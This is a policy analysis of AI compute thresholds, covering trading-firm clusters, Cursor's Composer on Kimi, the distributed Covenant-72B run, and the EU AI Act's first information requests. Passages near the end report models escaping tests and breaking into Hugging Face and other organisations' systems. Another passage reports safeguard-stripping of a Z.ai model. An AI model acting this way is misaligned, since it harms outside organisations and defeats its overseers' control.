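On these assumptions, the chips in XTX's disputed order could alone reach the threshold in the American state laws in just over three months if they were all used for a single training run. A trading firm with many researchers and markets to cover is unlikely to use them that way.

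### What the models do

XTX uses its models to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies. According to XTX Markets' job advert for an *HPC Infrastructure Support Engineer*, the cluster is for research to improve the firm's trading algorithms. 杨 reports that Jane Street also wants its new data centres partly for internal models that predict prices.

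Such a model takes in streams of market data and produces numbers, so it is probably not general-purpose. But the firms have not published their models' parameters, training data or compute. XTX might be training one very large model or thousands of small ones. Estimating compute as six operations per parameter per token also works poorly for a model that may not process tokens, so outsiders can use only the hardware method, which gives upper limits.

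Trading firms may be training language models too. McMurray writes that they use GPUs to train their own language models, which help researchers find useful signals in messy data such as satellite images. McMurray names no such model, and "train" could mean fine-tuning an open-weight one. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026) reports that trading firms and hedge funds are expanding dedicated AI laboratories, which makes it less safe to assume that their clusters run only price models.

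### Why these runs can fall outside the law

A training run at Kajaani would not fall under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models merely because it took place in the EU. As with Aramco's Metabrain, those rules generally do not cover a model that the firm keeps in-house, nor do they generally cover a narrow model.

| Type of model | Placed on the EU market | Used only inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
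| General-purpose | Covered, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Generally not covered |
| Price prediction only | Not covered by the general-purpose rules | Not covered by the general-purpose rules |

A model that predicts prices does not meet the Commission's indicative test, however much compute was used to train it, because it does not generate language, images or video. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring, but it does not list trading as a high-risk use.

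California's law also covers models that a developer uses only internally, so keeping a model private would not by itself exempt a training run above 10^26 operations. However, the law applies only to models designed for a wide range of tasks, which excludes a model built just to predict prices. The richest firms would not be exempt on revenue, since Jane Street earned almost 80 times the law's $500 million threshold in 2025.

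There is a good case for exempting narrow models. A bigger price model should only get better at predicting prices, not learn to write malware or give advice on pathogens as a bigger language model might. Requiring its developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks would therefore add paperwork but little safety. A price model could still do harm, for example if several firms' models sold the same assets at the same moment, but that risk falls to financial regulators, who already supervise automated trading.

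High-Flyer's experience only partly supports the objection that a firm can change what it does with its chips. The A100 cluster needed new links between chips and a lot of new software before it could train language models well, and DeepSeek trained V3 on different chips three years after the cluster was built. High-Flyer mainly carried over skilled engineers, money and experience of running thousands of chips together, all of which XTX and Jane Street also have. If XTX's new servers do hold eight linked Blackwell chips each, they are the same kind of machine that AI labs buy and would not need the conversion that the A100 cluster did.

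It is less clear whether the firms have a reason to switch. XTX built its own data centre because it could not lease enough computing power, and Minsky said that a shortage of chips was holding back many of Jane Street's ideas. A firm short of computing power would have to give up profitable trading research to train a chatbot. It might do so if its founder wanted to, as Liang did, or if trading became less profitable.

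If a trading firm trained a general-purpose model and released it in Europe, the AI Act would apply to it as to any other developer. Before then, though, a regulator may not know that the firm has the means to train one. The register of large chip clusters that Erben and colleagues suggested to the Commission would help, because it would list XTX's machines whatever they were used for. The register would not require the firm to evaluate its price models, but officials would know whom to ask if the firm began hiring people to build language models.

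## Cursor's Composer and Covenant-72B: compute contributed by several parties

A register of chip clusters works best when one company trains a whole model on its own machines, as a trading firm would. Two models from March 2026 do not fit that pattern. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Dozens of participants trained Covenant-72B together over the internet.

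### How Composer's base model became known

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March without saying that it had started from another company's model. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a program that displays each request and found a model name pointing to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi and said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

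Kimi's licence may have required Cursor to name the model. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause that obliges any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. The partnership with Fireworks AI may have had different terms.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi as the base model and describes two phases of further training. The first continued Kimi's pre-training on mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task several times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. The report gives neither the number of tokens nor the total compute.

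### Adding up the compute

Moonshot's part is easy to estimate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, and finished with 700 billion tokens in longer passages:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.07 × 10^13) = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

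Cursor's contribution is known only as a proportion of the total. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The article calls this a quarter of "the pretraining", but Robinson counted fine-tuning in Cursor's share, so he probably meant a quarter of all the training compute. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi model, and Cursor's *Composer* page gives the company's own share as 85%.

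| Model | Moonshot's compute (FLOP) | Cursor's compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | none | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

On these figures, both Composer models exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Kimi does not. Composer 2.5 would also have used more compute than any of the ten models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that came from outside the five well-known labs.

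Cursor's share may be too high as a measure of operations. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. At that rate, if reinforcement learning accounted for all of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Cursor would have generated and trained on 69 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used in all of Kimi's pre-training. Attention needs extra computation on long passages, which would lower the token estimate. Cursor may also have measured its share in chip time or money. Chips usually generate text at low utilisation, so a share of chip time would overstate the share of operations.

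Robinson's figure of a quarter could also refer only to the second half of Moonshot's work, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5. In that case, Cursor would have added 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. Composer 2 would fall under the European threshold only if Cursor's contribution were less than a quarter of the figure in the table.

The amount of hardware required is plausible. About 2,600 Nvidia B200s, a cluster only slightly larger than the one INF Tech rented in Jakarta, could perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Cursor used the newer B300.

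### Who answers for which part

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission set the threshold high to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, and expected only exceptional cases to exceed it. For Kimi K2.5, the threshold is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 10 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

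Composer 2 is one of the exceptions. If Cursor added three times Moonshot's compute, it exceeded the threshold by a factor of nine, and by a factor of 17 with Composer 2.5. Cursor would still be above the threshold even if its stated share of the compute were off by a large amount.

The Commission assumes that a modification of this size significantly changes what a model can do or how risky it is. Composer's test results only partly support this. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi scored 36.0. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi. Cursor measured only 65.1 for Kimi with its own software, so some of the apparent improvement depends on the testing set-up.

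Moonshot would then be responsible for Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold, and Cursor for Composer. Because the Commission also counts the compute used to produce the starting parameters, Composer is presumed to pose systemic risk if Cursor offers it in Europe. Cursor would have difficulty arguing that Composer is too specialised in programming to be general-purpose, since it also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a modifier's duties as limited to the modification. That limit makes sense for documents about training data, but nobody can evaluate the risks of Cursor's added training separately from the model it changed.

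The one-third rule applies only to developers other than the model's original provider. Orrick explains that later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, so the rule doesn't apply to Moonshot, which doubled Kimi K2's compute to make Kimi K2.5.

The compute threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider also depends on what the original developer has published. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. If Moonshot had kept its token count secret, a company modifying Kimi could have become a provider after 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP of added training, about 1/59 of the current threshold. A startup choosing a base model therefore has a legal reason to prefer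 a developer that discloses its compute.

Cursor is no longer outside the well-known labs. SpaceX, which also owns xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor had already said in its May launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that it and SpaceXAI were training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

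### Why modified models are hard to track

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP questioned Anysphere (Cursor's developer), Airbnb and DoorDash in a seven-month investigation. In their November 2026 report, the committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

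Composer supports this finding, since a curious user identified its base model, which did not appear in any official record. The user also had some luck, because Cursor had left Kimi's name in its traffic. A company could make its base model harder to identify by changing that one line of text.

Epoch AI's list of large models and Kumar and Manning's forecasts have a related weakness, because they do not count modified models separately. That is reasonable when fine-tuning adds 1% to the compute, but it would leave out Composer, whose second developer did most of the training.

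The committees' report also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars of compute. The one-third rule will never cover this kind of modification because it takes too little compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, while a third of Kimi's training compute would cost about $2.8 million. A threshold can identify a company that has invested heavily in a new model, but the size of a modification is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

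### Distillation

Composer may owe some of its ability to companies that contributed no compute to it at all. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, or training on their answers, on an industrial scale since late 2024. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarises the agencies' accusations:

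| Developer | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, used for Kimi models from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
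| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also point out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 excludes the cost of data obtained this way.

Distillation adds very little to a model's total under the compute formula. Suppose Moonshot's exchanges came to 10 billion tokens. Training Kimi on them once would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of the model's pre-training compute. Training Claude and GPT took far more compute, but the Commission's rules exclude it. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, Composer draws on the work of at least four developers, but its total includes compute from only two of them.

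### Proposals to repair the thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several methods, including distillation, that raise a model's abilities without a matching rise in training compute. For each method, it proposes a legal fix based on how much compute the method saves.

| Method | What the developer does | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
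| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse, including distillation | Uses a trained model to teach a new one | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Allow for a saving of 20–76% |
| More compute at the time of use | Lets the model reason longer or try more often | Count this compute too; 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times more training |

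Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because, in the data they examined, fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the Commission's one-third threshold. Their threshold was meant to determine when fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute under President Biden's revoked executive order, while the Commission's determines when a second company becomes a provider.

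The fix for expansion would be fairly easy to apply, because the developer knows that it expanded a model, and which one. Expansion reuses a smaller model's parameters, as LG did in South Korea's national competition. If this saves 20% of the compute, a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 10^25. If it saves 76%, 2.4 × 10^24 is enough. A regulator would have to pick a figure within that range.

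Distillation is much harder to adjust for. With a tenfold allowance, Kimi K2.5 would count as a 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP model, far above the European threshold, even if the copied answers had made little difference. Tenfold is the upper end of the estimated savings, and the actual saving depends on how much of the training relied on the teacher model. Developers also have a strong reason to conceal distillation that breaks another company's terms of use. The American companies whose models they copied may have better evidence of it than compute records provide, because the developers' questions passed through those companies' servers.

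Counting compute at the time of use is practical for Composer, which Cursor offers only through its own products, but not for every downloaded copy of Kimi.

### Covenant-72B

To train Composer, Cursor used chips in three regions, while Fireworks AI generated the practice attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the model's parameters to ordinary cloud storage. The model has a trillion parameters, but the changes took up only a few gigabytes. The clusters downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model without a direct connection to the training machines.

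Covenant-72B went further by distributing the pre-training among participants who did not need to know or trust one another. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a dense model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is nearly five times the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model and just under 5% of the systemic-risk threshold. Fine-tuning on another 14.8 billion tokens adds just over 1% to the compute.

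Ordinary training would be too slow over home or office connections, because the chips have to exchange their results at every step. In Covenant's method, each participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes. The participant's software then calculates how much each parameter has changed. From every block of 4,096 changes it sends only the 64 largest, each rounded to two bits, and saves the rest to add to the next round. This makes the message about 146 times smaller. Everyone downloads the selected messages, averages them and starts the next round from the same updated model. The exchange takes about 70 seconds, compared with more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model a seventh of the size that was also trained over the internet.

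Participants may cheat, because anyone can join and a blockchain network called Bittensor pays for useful work. A validator therefore checks whether a participant's update makes the model better at predicting text, both on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. An update that helps more on the other data earns a negative score, because it suggests that the participant copied someone else's work.

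At least 70 participants contributed to the Covenant-72B run, with an average of 16.9 in each round and a maximum of 20. Each needed at least eight B200s, which implies about 135 chips running at a time on average. Eight B200s are worth about $340,000 at the price Indosat paid in Jakarta, so the run was open to anyone with a data-centre machine. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give imply that each round covered about 200 million tokens, and the whole run would have taken roughly 80 days.

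By the same numbers, each chip performed about 5.3 × 10^14 counted operations per second during the 20-minute training periods, or 24% of a B200's peak. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but this is the share of time that chips spent training instead of exchanging data. An outsider who put 94.5% into the hardware formula would overestimate the compute fourfold.

The formula also leaves out the computation behind rejected updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, 7.5 more than the system used. If all participants did the same amount of computation, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 operations in total.

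### What any one supplier could see

Nobody could have observed the whole run through a single chip seller, cloud account or data centre. A participant who stayed from beginning to end would have contributed about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the average across 70 participants is 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A rule requiring cloud providers to report customers who used more than 10^23 FLOP would not have applied to any of them.

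The essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned in 2024 that a reporting threshold would show developers how finely to divide their runs. It left open whether training could be split across data centres with different owners. Covenant-72B shows that it can, at least at this scale. Dividing a run changes what suppliers can detect, but not whether the model meets the EU's thresholds, which apply to its total compute wherever the chips are.

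Covenant-72B was also not secret. During the run, the blockchain recorded who took part, though only by transferable identification numbers. The participants exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. A group that wanted to hide could use a private network and would not need to pay strangers to take part.

It is clearer who is legally responsible for the model than who owns the chips. According to Freshfields, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, although it can be the group itself. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is Covenant AI, the company whose researchers led the run and released the model. If a project had no company behind it, the Commission would have no obvious party to contact.

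### How fast internet training is growing

Lidin and colleagues list the size and training data of earlier models, so readers can estimate the compute used to train them. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
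| Psyche Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1's report appeared in December 2024 and Covenant-72B's in March 2026. Compute grew about eightfold in those 15 months, or 5.2 times a year. Epoch AI's median forecast assumed slightly slower growth for the largest runs, at 4.6 times a year. Three models are too few for a reliable trend, but if the rate continued, training over the internet would reach 10^25 FLOP around the start of 2028.

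Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B is roughly as capable as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

The method would also be harder to use for a 10^25 FLOP run. To finish in the same 80 days with the same machines, the run would need about 360 participants in every round instead of 17. Each would have to download every other participant's updates, so the exchange would take much longer unless the organisers found a way to combine updates along the way. Using fewer participants with bigger clusters would avoid this problem, but chip sellers and cloud providers can notice large clusters more easily.

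## The European Union's first information requests to model providers

The EU's AI Act still covers a model whose training run was split among many chip owners, because the Act's duties fall on whoever releases the model in Europe. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Commission has not named the companies, and it is not publicly known whether Meituan, China Telecom or any other developer from the earlier cases was among them.

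### Releasing a model in Europe

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office there. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, offering a model as a download, a cloud service or an app counts as placing it on the market. On that reading, Meituan placed LongCat-2.0 on the EU market when it uploaded the model's parameters to Hugging Face.

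Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A trading firm that trained its own language model and used it to screen job applicants in Paris could therefore become a provider without releasing the model. Aramco's use of Metabrain is harder to classify. The company sells oil abroad, but its engineers only use the model for advice, so it may not be essential to the sale. The Commission's interpretation is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

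Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That probably covers every model available in Europe on Epoch AI's list of 33, since the newest ones are from mid-2025. LongCat-2.0, Composer 2, Covenant-72B and Xing4.1-Preview came out later, so their providers don't get this delay.

### Notification at 10^25 FLOP

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider knows that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces the article and the lawmakers' reasoning, which is that developers plan large runs and set aside the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

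The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so training after the main run counts too. For example, a developer that plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of later training should notify the Commission when it settles on that plan, even though pre-training alone will not reach the threshold.

LongCat-2.0 probably crossed the threshold narrowly. If Meituan planned a European release and knew early that it would use 35 trillion tokens, it should have notified the Commission before testers saw the preview in April. The Commission would then have known about the run at least two months before outsiders could calculate its compute. It is not publicly known whether Meituan notified the Commission.

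A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. Meituan could point out that LongCat-2.0 took about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. But Meituan also advertised that the model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on a software repair test, which would weaken the argument. If the Commission rejects a provider's argument, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

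The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, or one above it whose provider never notified the Commission. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation lets the Act cover efficient developers such as DeepSeek, whose V3 model used a third of the threshold compute, but only if someone notices how capable the model is.

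Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*). No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission's press release on the August powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, links to guidelines, templates and two codes of practice, but not to a list. The Commission may leave out trade secrets, but the name of a released model is unlikely to be one. A list would show whether the Commission treats LongCat-2.0 as a systemic-risk model, and would help Epoch AI classify the 22 models it could not place above or below the threshold.

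### The limits of the open-source exemption

Developers who give a model away have fewer duties, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. To qualify, they must release it free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
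|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documents for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, evaluation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

LongCat-2.0 is close to the threshold. If Meituan had used slightly less compute, EU law would require only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, Meituan must also evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, report serious incidents and protect the parameters against theft, which makes little sense when anyone can download them.

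A foreign provider of a closed model must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing it, which gives officials someone to contact. The exemption also frees foreign developers of open-source models just below the threshold from this requirement, even though their models' parameters may spread much further.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had a year of voluntary contact with developers before its powers began. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used when discussions are not enough. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, according to an official speaking in March, some smaller providers had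 been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information. This is mildly encouraging about small developers, but the official could speak only about companies the office already knew.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined three-quarters of its annual turnover.

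*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission carries out inspections and imposes fines. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including the parameters, the source code and the machines that run it. It can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

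The Commission already has the parameters of an open-weight model. It can tell the model's size from them, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so officials would still need the training records to check how much compute the training used.

The office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about two per member of the unit, though some of those models will not be on the European market. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

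### The requests of August 2026

Reports give several dates for the requests, mostly because the Commission confirmed them in stages. The best evidence for 24 August is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with the AI Office on their behalf. The letters were titled "Simple request for information".

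| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends the requests |
| 26 August | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirms them in an interview; a spokesman gives the number as more than 30 |
| 29 August | Virkkunen writes about them on LinkedIn that weekend |
| 1 September | The Commission repeats the number to the wider press |

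Some later accounts, such as the summary of Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, date the letters themselves to 29 August. That can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them three days earlier.

The requests had two parts. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on the interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

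The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, the Commission chose developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. Most or all of the recipients therefore probably got copyright questions, and a smaller group had to answer questions about safety too.

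The copyright requests are more likely to have reached little-known developers, because the Commission selected companies based on what they had failed to publish, not how advanced their models were. The duty to publish a training-data summary also applies to models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and open-source models are not exempt.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission could punish a refusal to answer without proving that the model broke any other rule.

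### Which recipients are known

The Commission did not identify the companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP carried by The Star. The Commission's spokesman told Borak only that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately. Huxiu's commentary names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but says the full list is not public.

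Official confirmation came later, for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that Virkkunen discussed requests to both at a summit in Dublin in October. The requests followed two incidents that the companies had disclosed in July. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

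Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where these affected the EU and what changes they have made. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

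The recipients in Asia could include Meituan, China Telecom or one of the Korean developers, but they could equally be better-known companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. No public statement shows whether a request went to any of the developers in the earlier cases, including those in Europe, the Gulf and the United States.

The safety investigations have concentrated on companies that reported their own incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google also disclosed an incident, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. If an obscure developer's model did the same and the developer didn't report it, the Commission would have to hear about it from the victim or a whistleblower.

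### Models that nobody has released

The two investigations may also settle how far the Act applies to models that a developer uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. According to 张颖, the lawyer who wrote Huxiu's commentary, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research, and the company never meant to release it. She sees a gap in the law because its duties apply to finished products, while a model can be dangerous when its developer is still testing it.

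According to Stanciuc, the Commission may argue that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. Lawyers dispute this, as Constantin (2026) also reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

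The breadth of the research exclusion matters for companies that train large models for their own use. OpenAI and Anthropic have other models on the European market, so the Commission can question them as existing providers. A company such as Aramco may have none. If the exclusion is broad, it could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, test it for a year and have no duty to notify anyone until it decided to release it.

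The exclusion also weakens early notification. Developers should notify the Commission during training if they know a model will pass the threshold, but the model counts as research until they place it on the market. A developer that has not yet decided whether to release a model in Europe could claim it need not notify the Commission.

### Two codes of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's rules for models. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, which the Commission then has to assess. The AI Office says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign,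 as PPC Land reported.

The separate code on AI-generated content deals with labelling. It helps companies meet rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, which require them to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the Commission's press release.

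No major Chinese model developer had signed the labelling code by early August. In an earlier article, *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, 张颖 (2026) found that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company named in reports of the signing. Meta did sign this code, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, so a signature on one code is a poor guide to a company's position on the other. Companies can legally refuse to sign either code, and the lack of Chinese signatures on the labelling code is not evidence about training compute or safety tests.

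张颖 suggests that Chinese developers face a drawback either way. If they sign and promote their open-weight models in Europe, they may encourage Beijing to restrict exports of advanced models, which it is already considering. If they stay out, they face a slower, case-by-case review in Europe. This plausibly explains their absence, but she cites no company statement that confirms it.

### How much Chinese developers publish about safety

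SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, provides better evidence on openness. It looked for published safety tests for 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports the results, citing Reuters.

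| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety information that the researchers could not match to the particular model. The 3.6% figure counts every release equally, whether it is a small model from 2022 or a leading one from 2026, so the share among the largest models could be quite different. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them, and the count does not compare these companies with American or European developers.

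Low disclosure also does not prove that a company has broken European law. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and give the Commission the results if it asks, but not to publish those results. The training-data summary is the only document that every provider must publish, and SemiAnalysis did not count it.

Still, the figures show that outsiders can learn little about safety from these companies' releases. SemiAnalysis didn't include China Telecom or Meituan. Meituan's model card for LongCat-2.0 also has no safety results.

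### Worldwide reach and enforcement

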